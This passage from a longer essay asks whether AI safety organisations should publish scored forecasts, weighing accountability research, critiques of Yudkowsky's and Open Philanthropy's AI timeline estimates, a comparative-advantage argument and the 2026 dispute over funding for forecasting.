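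Sceptics ask for more than that. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026) argues that people who announce short timelines rely on stories and improvised models, when policy ought to rest on evidence. A natural reply is that governments have to decide under uncertainty anyway, and doing nothing is also a decision. Publishing a dated forecast commits the forecaster to a claim that later evidence can count against, though it gives sceptics no evidence today.

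### What scoring does to forecasters

Psychologists used to be fairly pessimistic about holding people responsible for results. Experiments suggested that it makes people anxious, less thorough and more attached to failing plans, and many researchers recommended judging people on how they reach their decisions instead. But most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks whose right answers the experimenters already knew. Even in this kind of research, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that judging people on their method improved their performance on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

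*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test, run in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. The tournament lasted from August 2014 to June 2015 and posed 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The 1,850 participants in the main experiment first took a 90-minute online course in forecasting. The researchers then told some participants that only accuracy would count, and others that only the quality of their method would count. They graded method partly on habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and partly on how useful other forecasters found the participants' written explanations. The remaining participants received both scores, weighted equally.

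| What forecasters had to answer for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and method equally | 0.297 |
| Method | 0.330 |
| Accuracy (separate comparison) | 0.282 |
| Nothing (separate comparison) | 0.411 |

These scores run from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. The people held accountable for accuracy did best, and their lead grew over the ten months.

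The largest gap in the table is also the least reliable, because Chang and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the group with no accountability. They recruited that group differently and gave it no training or feedback on its forecasts. The missing training probably doesn't explain the group's poor result, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy scored 0.269, about the same as the trained ones. The missing feedback may well explain part of it, since it is hard to learn from mistakes without hearing about them. The gap between the groups accountable for accuracy and for method is smaller but more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random.

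The forecasters in this tournament answered only to the researchers, who sent them their scores and rankings. A safety organisation could do the same internally with a spreadsheet that a manager reviews. The experiment is therefore good evidence for scoring forecasts, but it does not show whether a public audience would add anything.

The tournament also gave much quicker feedback than an AI organisation is likely to get. Participants held accountable for accuracy received new scores about three times a month. An organisation whose questions all resolve at the end of the year can learn from its scores only once a year, and it may have changed its model by then.

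Accountability seems to help least with the kind of forecast that matters most here, such as when AGI will arrive. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cited experiments in which accountability improved the calibration of people's probabilities, but only under certain conditions. Welton Chang studied those conditions in his doctoral dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), and found that accountability generally didn't improve people's judgment on tasks that were politically charged or where chance played a large part, and sometimes made it worse. The arrival of AGI is an increasingly political subject, and its date depends partly on chance. Accountability looks more likely to improve forecasts of next year's benchmark scores.

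Grading people on their method did have one clear benefit in the tournament. They did more to improve other people's forecasts than people graded on accuracy did. Chang and colleagues measured this by counting the explanations that participants wrote and how often readers changed their own forecasts after reading them, and by checking whether the changes made those readers more accurate. People graded on both method and accuracy were more accurate than those graded on method alone and more useful to readers than those graded on accuracy alone. An organisation that wants to save others from rederiving its arguments should therefore publish its reasons with its numbers, and ask readers whether the reasons helped.

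Forecasters can also do well without any public record. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated and good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, although they wrote for officials, not the public. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on forecasts that mattered more for policy. One plausible explanation is that they expected more blame for a confident mistake than for an overly cautious forecast. If so, publication could make safety organisations hedge more, which would make each forecast less informative. Proper scoring rules penalise this kind of hedging, but journalists and politicians don't use them.

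### Whether audiences reward calibration

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested whether people notice overconfidence by asking participants to judge witnesses in mock trials. Confident witnesses seemed more credible at first. But when participants learned that a witness had made an error, the witness lost more credibility if they had been sure about it than if they had expressed doubt, and the less confident witness could end up more credible.

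This is encouraging for careful forecasters, but the experimenters told participants about the error within minutes. A forecast about AI may take ten years to fail, and by then most of its original audience will have forgotten it. A complete published record would help, because a journalist or official could check in a few minutes whether a confident speaker had been wrong before.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with about 4,800 participants. Participants preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but they didn't penalise advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to pick the one whose advice acknowledged uncertainty. An organisation that says only that AGI's date is hard to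 predict may therefore make a worse impression than one that says "10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2055", even if both hold the same beliefs.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, also found that uncertainty reduced trust less when it was expressed in numbers rather than words. The five experiments, one of them run on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and used statistics on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Telling people that a figure was uncertain slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source. Most of the loss came from verbal statements, and a numerical range did little harm.

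None of these experiments involved AI safety organisations. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about existing facts, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future, particularly when the forecaster is asking for money or a new law. The results suggest that an organisation would lose little trust by publishing honest ranges. They are weaker evidence that it would gain trust, because audiences punished overconfidence only after somebody had shown them the mistake.

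### A record assembled by a critic

Other people can compile a forecaster's record even if the forecaster refuses to publish one. In 2022, after Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity could now hope only to "die with dignity", Garfinkel worried that newcomers to the field were taking this view on trust. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He supported this with six examples from Yudkowsky's record, which he described as cherry-picked.

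Two of Yudkowsky's forecasts were fairly clear misses. At about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The rest were more debatable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team making a few discoveries and producing an AI that could rewrite its own code, with little need for computing power. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output might grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Garfinkel thought that the importance of huge amounts of computing power and data in modern AI was strong evidence against this scenario. He also criticised Yudkowsky for treating two sets of arguments about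 AI risk as stronger than they were, and for not publicly acknowledging his mixed record.

Nobody can calculate a score from this list. Even the two clear misses have dates but no probabilities, and Yudkowsky had already disowned his work from before 2003. More seriously, a list of failures doesn't show how many claims someone made in total. A critic could list six mistakes by someone who made 60 bold claims and was right about 54, or by someone who made seven and was right about one.

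Garfinkel was unusually open about these limits. He said a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better, and thought there was about a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something in the post. A commenter on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* asked why he hadn't found a fairer sample if he knew the examples were cherry-picked. Garfinkel later explained that he had noticed the examples while reading old papers and mailing lists, had used the ones that came to mind, and hadn't wanted to spend the time on a thorough review. He conceded that the post didn't adequately support its main claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, but still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

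Some of Garfinkel's critics objected to the whole exercise. One argued that such a post could be written about anyone who has ever made a big claim, and that people who work on something new should be expected to have a mixed record. On this view, readers should look to Yudkowsky for ideas worth taking seriously and discount his exact probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but replied that people making decisions also need the probabilities.

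Another participant showed why with an example about preventing pandemics that could cause human extinction. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, this work makes a difference to humanity's survival in only one future in 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50%, the work matters in half of them, so its value differs 5,000-fold between the two estimates. The other side answered that few real decisions are this simple, and that grant-makers should let people with different views each guide part of their spending. But someone still has to decide how much money each view gets to guide, and past accuracy is one reasonable thing to consider.

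If Yudkowsky had kept a full list of dated probabilities since 1999, Garfinkel could still have picked out the worst ones, but anyone could have compared them with the rest in an afternoon. Without the list, Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the sample is unfair but can't show what a fair one would look like. The complaint that quiet people have no mistakes to quote would also be much weaker if they had to publish too, since they could no longer look reliable just by declining to forecast.

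### Open Philanthropy's numbers

Open Philanthropy took the opposite approach. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, published a draft report with a median forecast of about 2050 for "transformative AI". Bio Anchors, as the report is usually known, used biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. It then estimated how fast "effective compute" (the computation developers can afford, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) would grow. Transformative AI becomes feasible when effective compute reaches the required amount.

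Because Cotra had published the whole model, other people could find out which part went wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, draws on John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

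If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of the best model in 2020, it would take about 22 years to reach that level at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox later put Epoch AI's figures into a newer version of the model and got a date of 2030.

Readers can also see where the 30% came from. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, or progress of about 68% a year. She thought progress on transformative AI would be slower than on a narrow benchmark that researchers could target directly, so she assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years, or progress of 22% to 41% a year. Even 68% would have been much too low.

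Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. According to Alexander, the blogger nostalgebraist quoted this warning as a reason for doubt, and Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for some of its most important inputs. This is probably the best example in the field of critics improving on a published forecast, and they could not have done it if Open Philanthropy had released only the year 2050.

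Kokotajlo has said that he changed the inputs in the spreadsheet from Cotra's report to ones he thought more accurate, and got a median of around 2030. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that their intuition came first and the inputs afterwards. This is a fair objection to treating the model's output as independent evidence. But the spreadsheet still let Cotra and Kokotajlo see which inputs they disagreed about, and some of those inputs were measurable.

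Yudkowsky had opened this dispute in December 2025 with a broader accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). He said that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford, part of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had underestimated AI before ChatGPT. He described their position as a median timeline of 30 years or more and a chance of "utter ruin" below 10%. He also thought that these beliefs had controlled funding and crowded out better ones, and he asked insiders to prove him wrong.

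A published forecast doesn't necessarily reveal how an organisation makes decisions. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's work from the inside, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% risk was a reasonable summary of its views in 2020. Another said that most of its AI safety money had still gone to projects aimed at scenarios where AI came earlier and was more dangerous, because staff believed they could make more difference there. This commenter cited a 2016 post in which Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, said that a chance of more than 10% before 2036 was important to how highly he prioritised AI.

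Yudkowsky didn't accept this as a defence. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, just as people start moving towards the lifeboats. He objected both to the number and to the authority it gained from a large funder. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed with parts of the reports at the time, replied that they were honest attempts to work things out in public and had made more detailed discussion possible. Both can be right, because a funder's forecast gives critics something specific to attack but also gives people who want its money a reason to agree. One researcher at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy recalled that the funder's staff had refused to tell him their views for this reason.

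Five years later, people still disagreed about whether Cotra's forecast had failed. Alexander considered a date in the 2050s no longer plausible for AGI. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that Cotra had forecast software capable of making the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year, which is more specific than AGI. Barnett's median for that was around 2045, and he thought the report's timelines had not been falsified. Another commenter, titotal, noted that nobody could yet call either side's timelines bad, because the event hadn't happened. Because Cotra's definition was written down, readers can at least see that Barnett and Alexander are partly talking about different things.

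Yudkowsky gave no comparable definition. A LessWrong commenter tried to reconstruct his timeline from an even-odds bet with Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and from a December 2022 tweet about whether newly conceived children would live to see kindergarten. The commenter inferred from these a median between 2028 and 2030, and estimated that Yudkowsky would beat Cotra if AI able to replace humanity arrived before 2037, and lose otherwise. But the bet and the tweet were partly jokes. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying "a bunch of wrong stuff", and that he had called Cotra's timelines too long only because people insisted on knowing the direction of her error.

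Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction. But the exchange shows how staying silent can protect a forecaster. Cotra published her median, while Yudkowsky's critics have to argue about whether he had one. If he had published even a very wide distribution, readers could have scored it alongside hers.

Yudkowsky also didn't know that some of the people he criticised had better forecasts, because they hadn't published them. The philosopher Toby Ord replied with the results of a private exercise from 2017, in which he had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for when AGI would arrive. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, much earlier than Cotra's date and in line with many forecasts made today.

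Ord's figures seriously weaken Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, but they would have been far more useful in 2017, when a student or donor could have acted on them. Because they were published eight years later, outsiders also have to trust that Ord's records are complete and that no other group ran a similar exercise, got embarrassing results and kept quiet. Memory can't replace the record either, since the philosopher William MacAskill recalled in the same discussion that Ord's median had been 15 years away, when it was 17 on Ord's own curve.

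*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), the most hostile assessment of Bio Anchors, argues that the report probably made effective altruists' policies worse. It objects that averaging several estimates works only if each comes from a sensible method. One of Cotra's comparisons used all the computation performed by animal brains during evolution, over 90% of it by nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander had already argued that the odder comparisons hardly matter, because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out and the middle one gives almost the same date by itself. His argument defends the date but not the method, and a reader who saw 169 pages of equations and graphs could easily have thought the date was better supported than it was.

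A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* thought that forecasters should not publish estimates that need so many caveats. In 2015 this commenter had to estimate the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The published report gave no figure, explained why none would be useful, and set out how to respond to different developments.

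This was sensible for the car-parts market, where readers could wait and see. But Open Philanthropy had to decide each year how much to spend on AI and how much to save, which depended on some view of when AI would arrive. If it had withheld the estimate, it would still have acted on one, but Hobbhahn and nostalgebraist could not have corrected it.

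## The comparative-advantage argument against publishing

An organisation can accept that scoring improves forecasts and that outsiders would benefit from a public record, and still decline to publish because its staff have better things to do. This objection relies on the economic idea of comparative advantage, which means being able to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than others can. The opportunity cost is what the same time or money would have produced in its best other use. In full, the argument runs as follows:

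1. Staff time at safety organisations is scarce.
2. When staff make forecasts, they do less research.
3. Specialist forecasters give up less to produce the same forecasts.
4. The specialists' forecasts can replace the organisation's own.
5. The organisation should therefore do research and use the specialists' forecasts.

No safety researcher seems to have published all these steps together. The list is a reconstruction from MIRI's 2013 and 2014 strategy documents, 2022 LessWrong comments, and career advice for people who want to work on AI risk.

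### Where the argument comes from

MIRI came closest to making this argument. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) chose to concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that could improve itself and still keep humane values. It did so partly because it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, and partly because mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's assumptions about the future. It gave only a minority of its research budget to "strategic research", which included studying how technologies would evolve. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI planned to finish a few strategic projects and then leave most such work to others, mainly Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

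MIRI didn't discuss published probabilities in either document. In 2013 it partly contradicted the argument when it found good strategic research "difficult to purchase", because very few people knew enough to contribute and most of the existing analysis wasn't written up clearly enough for others to catch up. An organisation can't leave the work to specialists if it can't find capable ones. Depending on another group is also risky, because the group may close, as the Future of Humanity Institute did in 2024.

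MIRI's evidence didn't establish a comparative advantage either. MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory of Friendly AI. This suggests that he was good at the research, but someone who is better than a colleague at two jobs can have a comparative advantage over that colleague in at most one of them. Whether Yudkowsky's was in research also depends on how good he was at strategy, which he had just spent most of January to March on.

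The complaint about time came up in 2022, when Jotto999 criticised Yudkowsky for having no scored record. The commenter MondSemmel suggested that Metaculus might be "a huge time commitment with no payoff", because its points were worth nothing and, as far as MondSemmel knew, it penalised people who didn't keep updating their forecasts. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky would have learned how well calibrated he was and how he compared with other forecasters. Kokotajlo's concession that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him comes close to the premise that other people's forecasts can replace one's own.

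Holden Karnofsky's list of high-value AI jobs on his blog, Cold Takes, treats forecasting as a separate occupation. It gives technical ability as the main requirement for safety research and a strong forecasting record as the requirement for forecasting. Karnofsky also thought people are generally far better at their own jobs than at anything else. But he noted people can pursue forecasting part-time, so a safety researcher could presumably do some too.

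### A worked example

Suppose that in one month a safety lab can produce either four research results or two forecast reports, and a forecasting group can produce either one result or one report.

| | Research results per month | Forecast reports per month | Results given up per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lab | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecasting group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lab is better at both jobs, but it gives up two research results for each forecasting report it produces, while the group gives up only one. The group therefore has the comparative advantage in forecasting. Suppose the lab has been spending a month on forecasting and the group two months on research. If they swap, the lab produces four more results and two fewer reports, while the group produces two fewer results and two more reports. Together they gain two results and lose no reports.

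The arithmetic is right, but the gain depends on somebody persuading the group to move two months from research to forecasting. In a market the lab would pay for the reports, and any payment worth between one and two results per report would leave both sides better off. If the lab expects to read the reports for free, a funder that supports both organisations may have to arrange the swap.

The example also assumes that a report is worth the same whoever writes it. Suppose the lab's report is worth *b* research results more than the group's, perhaps because it draws on unpublished work or shows outsiders how good the lab's judgement is. The swap gains two results but replaces two of the lab's reports with two of the group's, which loses 2*b*. The net gain is 2 − 2*b*, so the conclusion reverses once *b* is greater than 1. For that to happen, the lab's report has to be worth more than two results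 if the group's is worth one, or more than five if the group's is worth four, which is only 25% more.

The lab's report is harder to justify if the specialists are going to publish anyway. The specialists do no safety research, so they give up no research time by publishing, and the lab can read their reports however it spends its own time. The lab then has to choose between four results and two reports of its own, so a report is worth writing only if what it adds to the specialists' reports is worth more than two results.

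Nobody has measured these exchange rates, and they would differ between labs and between questions. But the example shows that being better at forecasting than the specialists isn't enough reason for a lab to make forecasts. The lab also needs to know how much research it would lose, and how much more a forecast is worth when it comes from the lab itself.

### How much research a forecast costs

An organisation can publish a legible forecast in much less than half a month. Jotto999 had made forecasts on 1,114 Metaculus questions, putting very little effort into most of them and never updating them. Even a large survey can take the equivalent of only one or two working weeks for one person. Lifland logged 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition of an annual survey in which hundreds of people forecast AI benchmark scores, revenue and other measures, and guessed that others had spent a total of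 20 to 60 hours helping. Lifland still found the decision to run it borderline, because it was unclear how much good the survey did.

If every researcher at a lab spent ten hours a year on forecasts, the lab would lose about 0.5% of its research time. Staff time is scarce, but many organisations spend more of it on a single annual retreat.

Quick forecasts can build a record, but they are less likely to produce new ideas. In *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, Lifland said that much of the value of forecasting AI risk comes from the investigation and the ways of thinking it produces, not from the final number. He added that this takes more than a few hours of talented people's time. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* quotes him as saying that AI safety most needs "deep research into specific topics rather than shallow guesses".

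The time an organisation needs to spend on forecasting therefore depends on what it wants from it. A few dozen short forecasts a year will help outsiders test its judgement more than one long report would, because a track record needs many independent questions. If the organisation wants to understand how AI is likely to develop, it may need months of a researcher's time, and the comparative-advantage argument is then much stronger.

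The lab may also have done most of the work already, if it wrote down the view of timing behind its research plans. Suppose the lab in the example has finished an internal report and needs two more working days to define its terms, remove confidential details and put it online. The lab produces four results in a month of 20 working days, so it would give up 0.4 results to publish this report, compared with two for a report written from scratch. Publishing is then worthwhile if it adds a fifth of the value that a new report would have to add.

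Publishing may take more than two days, because internal forecasts are often too vague for outsiders to score and someone has to deal with critics and journalists afterwards. But the comparative-advantage argument is about the work of making forecasts, which the lab has already done, so specialists can't save it that time.

Forecasting can also make research more valuable, for example by steering a lab away from a method that will be obsolete before it is ready. The lab in the example produces 48 results in a year of pure research and 44 if it spends one month on forecasting. To make up for the four lost results, the remaining 44 would have to be about 9% more valuable on average. This seems possible for a lab that is choosing a new research programme, but less likely for one that is halfway through a programme it has good reasons to finish. The lab should count only the improvement beyond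 what it could have gained by reading the specialists' forecasts.

### What specialists can't replace

Whether a safety lab or a generalist forecaster gives up less by making a forecast depends on the question. A generalist is probably well placed to estimate whether a government will pass a particular law, because the work is mostly finding similar cases and following the news. A safety lab would have to learn about the legislature first. But the lab's researchers already know most of what is relevant to whether their own method for detecting deception will still work on next year's models.

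Suppose the lab could write five reports a month on questions in its own field, while the forecasting group could still write only one. The lab would then give up 0.8 results for each report, less than the one result that the group gives up. It would have a comparative advantage in forecasting as well as an absolute one, so, by this argument, it should forecast.

A lab may also have information that specialists lack, such as its own unpublished results or internal company data like the Anthropic data METR had access to in 2026. It could brief the specialists privately, but this takes time, and the company that supplied the data may not allow it. A published forecast can pass on some of what the lab knows without revealing the data, though a confidentiality agreement may rule this out too.

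The weakest premise is that a specialist's forecast can replace the organisation's own. A specialist's record is no evidence about the organisation's judgement, just as one surgeon's survival rates are no evidence about a colleague's skill. The premise is roughly true if the organisation only wants a date to plan around, and a reader who just wants to know when AGI is likely to arrive can go straight to the specialist.

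This matters most for organisations that ask people to trust their view of the future. If a group mainly produces software for testing AI models, customers can judge the software, and a forecasting record would tell them little. But a group whose main product is advice about what governments should do before AGI arrives is largely offering its judgement about the future, so *b* in the worked example is much larger for that group.

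But *b* can be small even if nobody else can supply the record. Two reports a year with five questions each would give a lab at most ten resolved questions a year, so outsiders couldn't learn much about its judgement for years. The lab could reasonably decide that the research is worth more, or publish a larger number of shorter forecasts.

An organisation that relies on this argument has to use the specialists' forecasts. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's existential-risk tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI far lower than MIRI does, so MIRI would have to give up its central message if it adopted their number. MIRI may well have good reasons to think the superforecasters are wrong, but then it has its own forecast and can't also say that forecasting is best left to specialists.

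The argument works best for organisations that mostly agree with the specialists. They can use a published forecast for planning, tell donors which one they use, and spend their time on research. An organisation that disagrees with the specialists can't use their forecasts in place of its own.

### Whether better forecasts change anyone's plans

Even a forecast that takes little effort is a waste of time if nobody will act on it. Several people in the field made this objection to work on AI timelines in 2022. An AI policy researcher at OpenAI agreed that the early work had been useful, because it showed that many experts thought AGI was plausible this century. But the researcher argued that credible surveys and long reports had since established this, and that one more was unlikely to persuade people who still weren't convinced.

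The same researcher doubted that advance knowledge helped much in practice. Colleagues at OpenAI had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, and it did. But somebody still had to test each system, coordinate with other organisations and persuade people who had ignored the earlier projections. The researcher thought most sensible policies, such as assessing the risks of new systems more rigorously, would be the same across any reasonable range of timelines and would differ only between extremes such as one year and 100 years.

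johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, made a similar claim about technical research. One reader preferred a weaker version, that timelines aren't uniquely important and that the next hour of forecasting would be better spent on other questions. This reader also suggested why people discuss timelines so much. Far more people are deciding whether to work on AI safety at all than are choosing between alignment methods, and a clear, robust model in which AGI could come soon is a good way to convince them.

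If that is right, a lab may gain little from refining its timeline for its own use, while outsiders gain more from seeing a well-explained one. Specialists can provide that explanation, unless outsiders want to know what safety researchers themselves expect.

Carl Shulman, whom MIRI had assigned to strategic research in 2013, replied to the OpenAI researcher that some decisions are very sensitive to timelines. Doubling the chance of AGI within ten years doubles the expected value of a project that helps only if AGI arrives by then. Suppose such a project costs $50 million and would be worth $300 million if AGI arrived in time. Its expected value is $30 million at a 10% chance, so a funder should reject it, but $60 million at a 20% chance, so the funder should accept. Another commenter noted that a technology that takes 30 years to have any effect has less than an even chance of being ready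 in time if the median date for AGI is 20 years away.

These examples are mainly about funders and people choosing long projects. The OpenAI researcher accepted that funding an AI lab or buying computing power could be more sensitive to timelines than the policy work in the original argument. A forecast is more useful to an organisation with a large budget it can redirect than to a small lab that will do the same research whether AGI is eight or 12 years away.

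The same issue came up when the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered a prize of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities about AI. One critic worried that the money would draw people away from solving problems and into predicting them. The critic also thought research informs forecasts more readily than forecasts inform research, which suggests that a lab can help forecasters just by publishing its research. A commenter replied that if the fund became convinced the danger was very high, it might spend almost all its money on AI. The fund could therefore have been right to offer the prize, even if the critic was right about how most researchers should spend their time.

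Forecasts can also change plans for the worse. Elmore has seen people abandon projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, because they treat the median date as a deadline. Suppose a project will be ready in 2032, and its leader thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will arrive by then. The project still has a 40% chance of being ready in time, so its expected value is 40% of its full value. A rushed alternative that is a third as valuable and has a 75% chance of being ready in time has an expected value of 25% of the original's full value, so the leader should keep going with the original.

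One of Elmore's readers agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought they should plan around the whole distribution instead. The reader also thought timeline models had helped the field's strategy and made AI risk seem more real to people in government. Elmore was less impressed because she thought the models cause panic and tempt people to quibble about dates. They disagree mainly about how much more effort to put into improving the estimates, which is the question that matters for a lab with limited time.

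### The 2026 dispute over forecasting money

The comparative-advantage argument assumes that specialists produce something useful. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned this. Its author, whom commenters address as Marcus, had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year. He pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, which makes his scepticism a little more credible.

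Marcus estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year on Metaculus. He wanted to see tangible results for that much money, and he cited what other causes had achieved: hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, and AI laws that had passed or nearly passed. He knew of very few cases in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision on an issue effective altruists care about. He suspected that they kept paying for forecasting because it was part of their culture and felt like a game.

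The $100 million figure is rough. Marcus added up grants from the spreadsheets of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A member of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, told him that the centre had not received the millions he attributed to it, and he promised a correction. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund alone granted $15.9 million in 2025, so another commenter seems to have guessed too low in saying that perhaps $10 million a year of money for AI and the long-term future went to forecasting, even counting groups such as METR. The fund has since closed, though Marcus expected Coefficient Giving to keep making at least $5 million of forecasting grants a year.

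Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to scale up their models and had advised senior US national security officials. He couldn't share many details. His best public example was the institute's existential-risk tournament, whose forecasters expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The institute also found that progress on those benchmarks explained little of the disagreement about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later cited the tournament when it invited proposals for better benchmarks, and Rosenberg said his team had been told that the tournament contributed to that decision.

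Critics answered that a forecast can inform a decision without improving it. Marcus thought that helping AI companies might do more harm than good, but said he didn't have enough information to know. The institute has mostly shared the details of its influence with its funders and let them judge its value. This may be enough for the funders, but everyone else has to take the institute's word for it, which is awkward for an organisation that wants people to make claims others can check.

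Rosenberg also thought Marcus was making the wrong comparison, because the effects of a think tank or a public data source are spread out and hard to count. Either will look worse than a malaria charity even if it is doing well. This is fair, and it applies to safety research too. One commenter noticed that Marcus's list of successes contained no advances in technical AI safety. The worked example treats a research result as having a known value, but a lab that refuses to forecast until somebody proves forecasting helps should ask for the same proof about its research.

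Most of this dispute is about whether to fund forecasting specialists. The $100 million, the closure of the Forecasting Fund and the confidential influence on AI companies matter to a donor deciding whether to support Metaculus or the Forecasting Research Institute. They have little bearing on whether a safety organisation should spend a few days a year publishing its own forecasts, because it can do that without building a website or running a tournament.

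Marcus advises starting with a problem and then choosing a tool, so a safety organisation shouldn't publish forecasts just because its peers do. But if its problem is that donors and officials can't tell whether its staff understand where AI is going, a scored record is a fairly direct solution. He also warns that forecasting is fun and feels productive, which is a good reason to limit the hours spent on it. An afternoon spent arguing over whether a probability should be 57% or 53% is probably wasted.

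A Founders Pledge employee who had investigated a forecasting grant similarly doubted that any important institution would respond differently to 63% and 65%. This is a reason for donors to spend less on making good forecasters slightly more accurate. But the same employee found that people at organisations taking up forecasting valued the process more than the numbers. The process made them write useful questions, exposed important disagreements and let them compare each other's judgement. A safety organisation can't buy these benefits from a specialist, because its own staff have to take part, but it could get them without publishing anything.

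Marcus also suggested that people could ask three smart friends instead of using prediction markets. A researcher who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of experimental results, replied that this is also forecasting, and that research on forecasting shows how to do it better. Averaging even five people's forecasts gives much of the benefit of a larger crowd. In this researcher's work, averaging cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the rest by about another 60%, leaving about 16% of the original error. Forecasts of AGI may not improve nearly as much, because people in the same field can all make the same mistake. But a safety organisation could collect forecasts from five of its staff and publish them with their average in under a day.

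Rosenberg himself gave a good reason not to leave all forecasting to specialists. He had been underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters, who had often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. He thought forecasts were most useful alongside detailed research reports, ideally by several experts who disagree, but that such reports often didn't exist. Safety organisations employ many of the people who could write them. If those organisations all left forecasting to specialists, the specialists would have less research to draw on.

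Rosenberg also expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. This would weaken the comparative-advantage argument only if AI speeds up forecasting more than research. If it speeds up both by the same factor, the lab in the example still gives up two results for each report. And if an AI system makes the forecasts with little help from the lab's staff, the record will mostly be evidence about the system's judgement rather than the staff's.

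## Whose forecasts of AI have been most accurate

A safety organisation that leaves forecasting to specialists needs specialists who are good at forecasting AI. Superforecasters became known for their accuracy on geopolitical questions. On AI, they have usually underestimated progress and made larger errors than AI experts. The studies mostly agree on this, but they cover only a few dozen questions, many of them about benchmark scores during a period of unusually fast progress. They provide very little evidence about who is right about the danger from AI.

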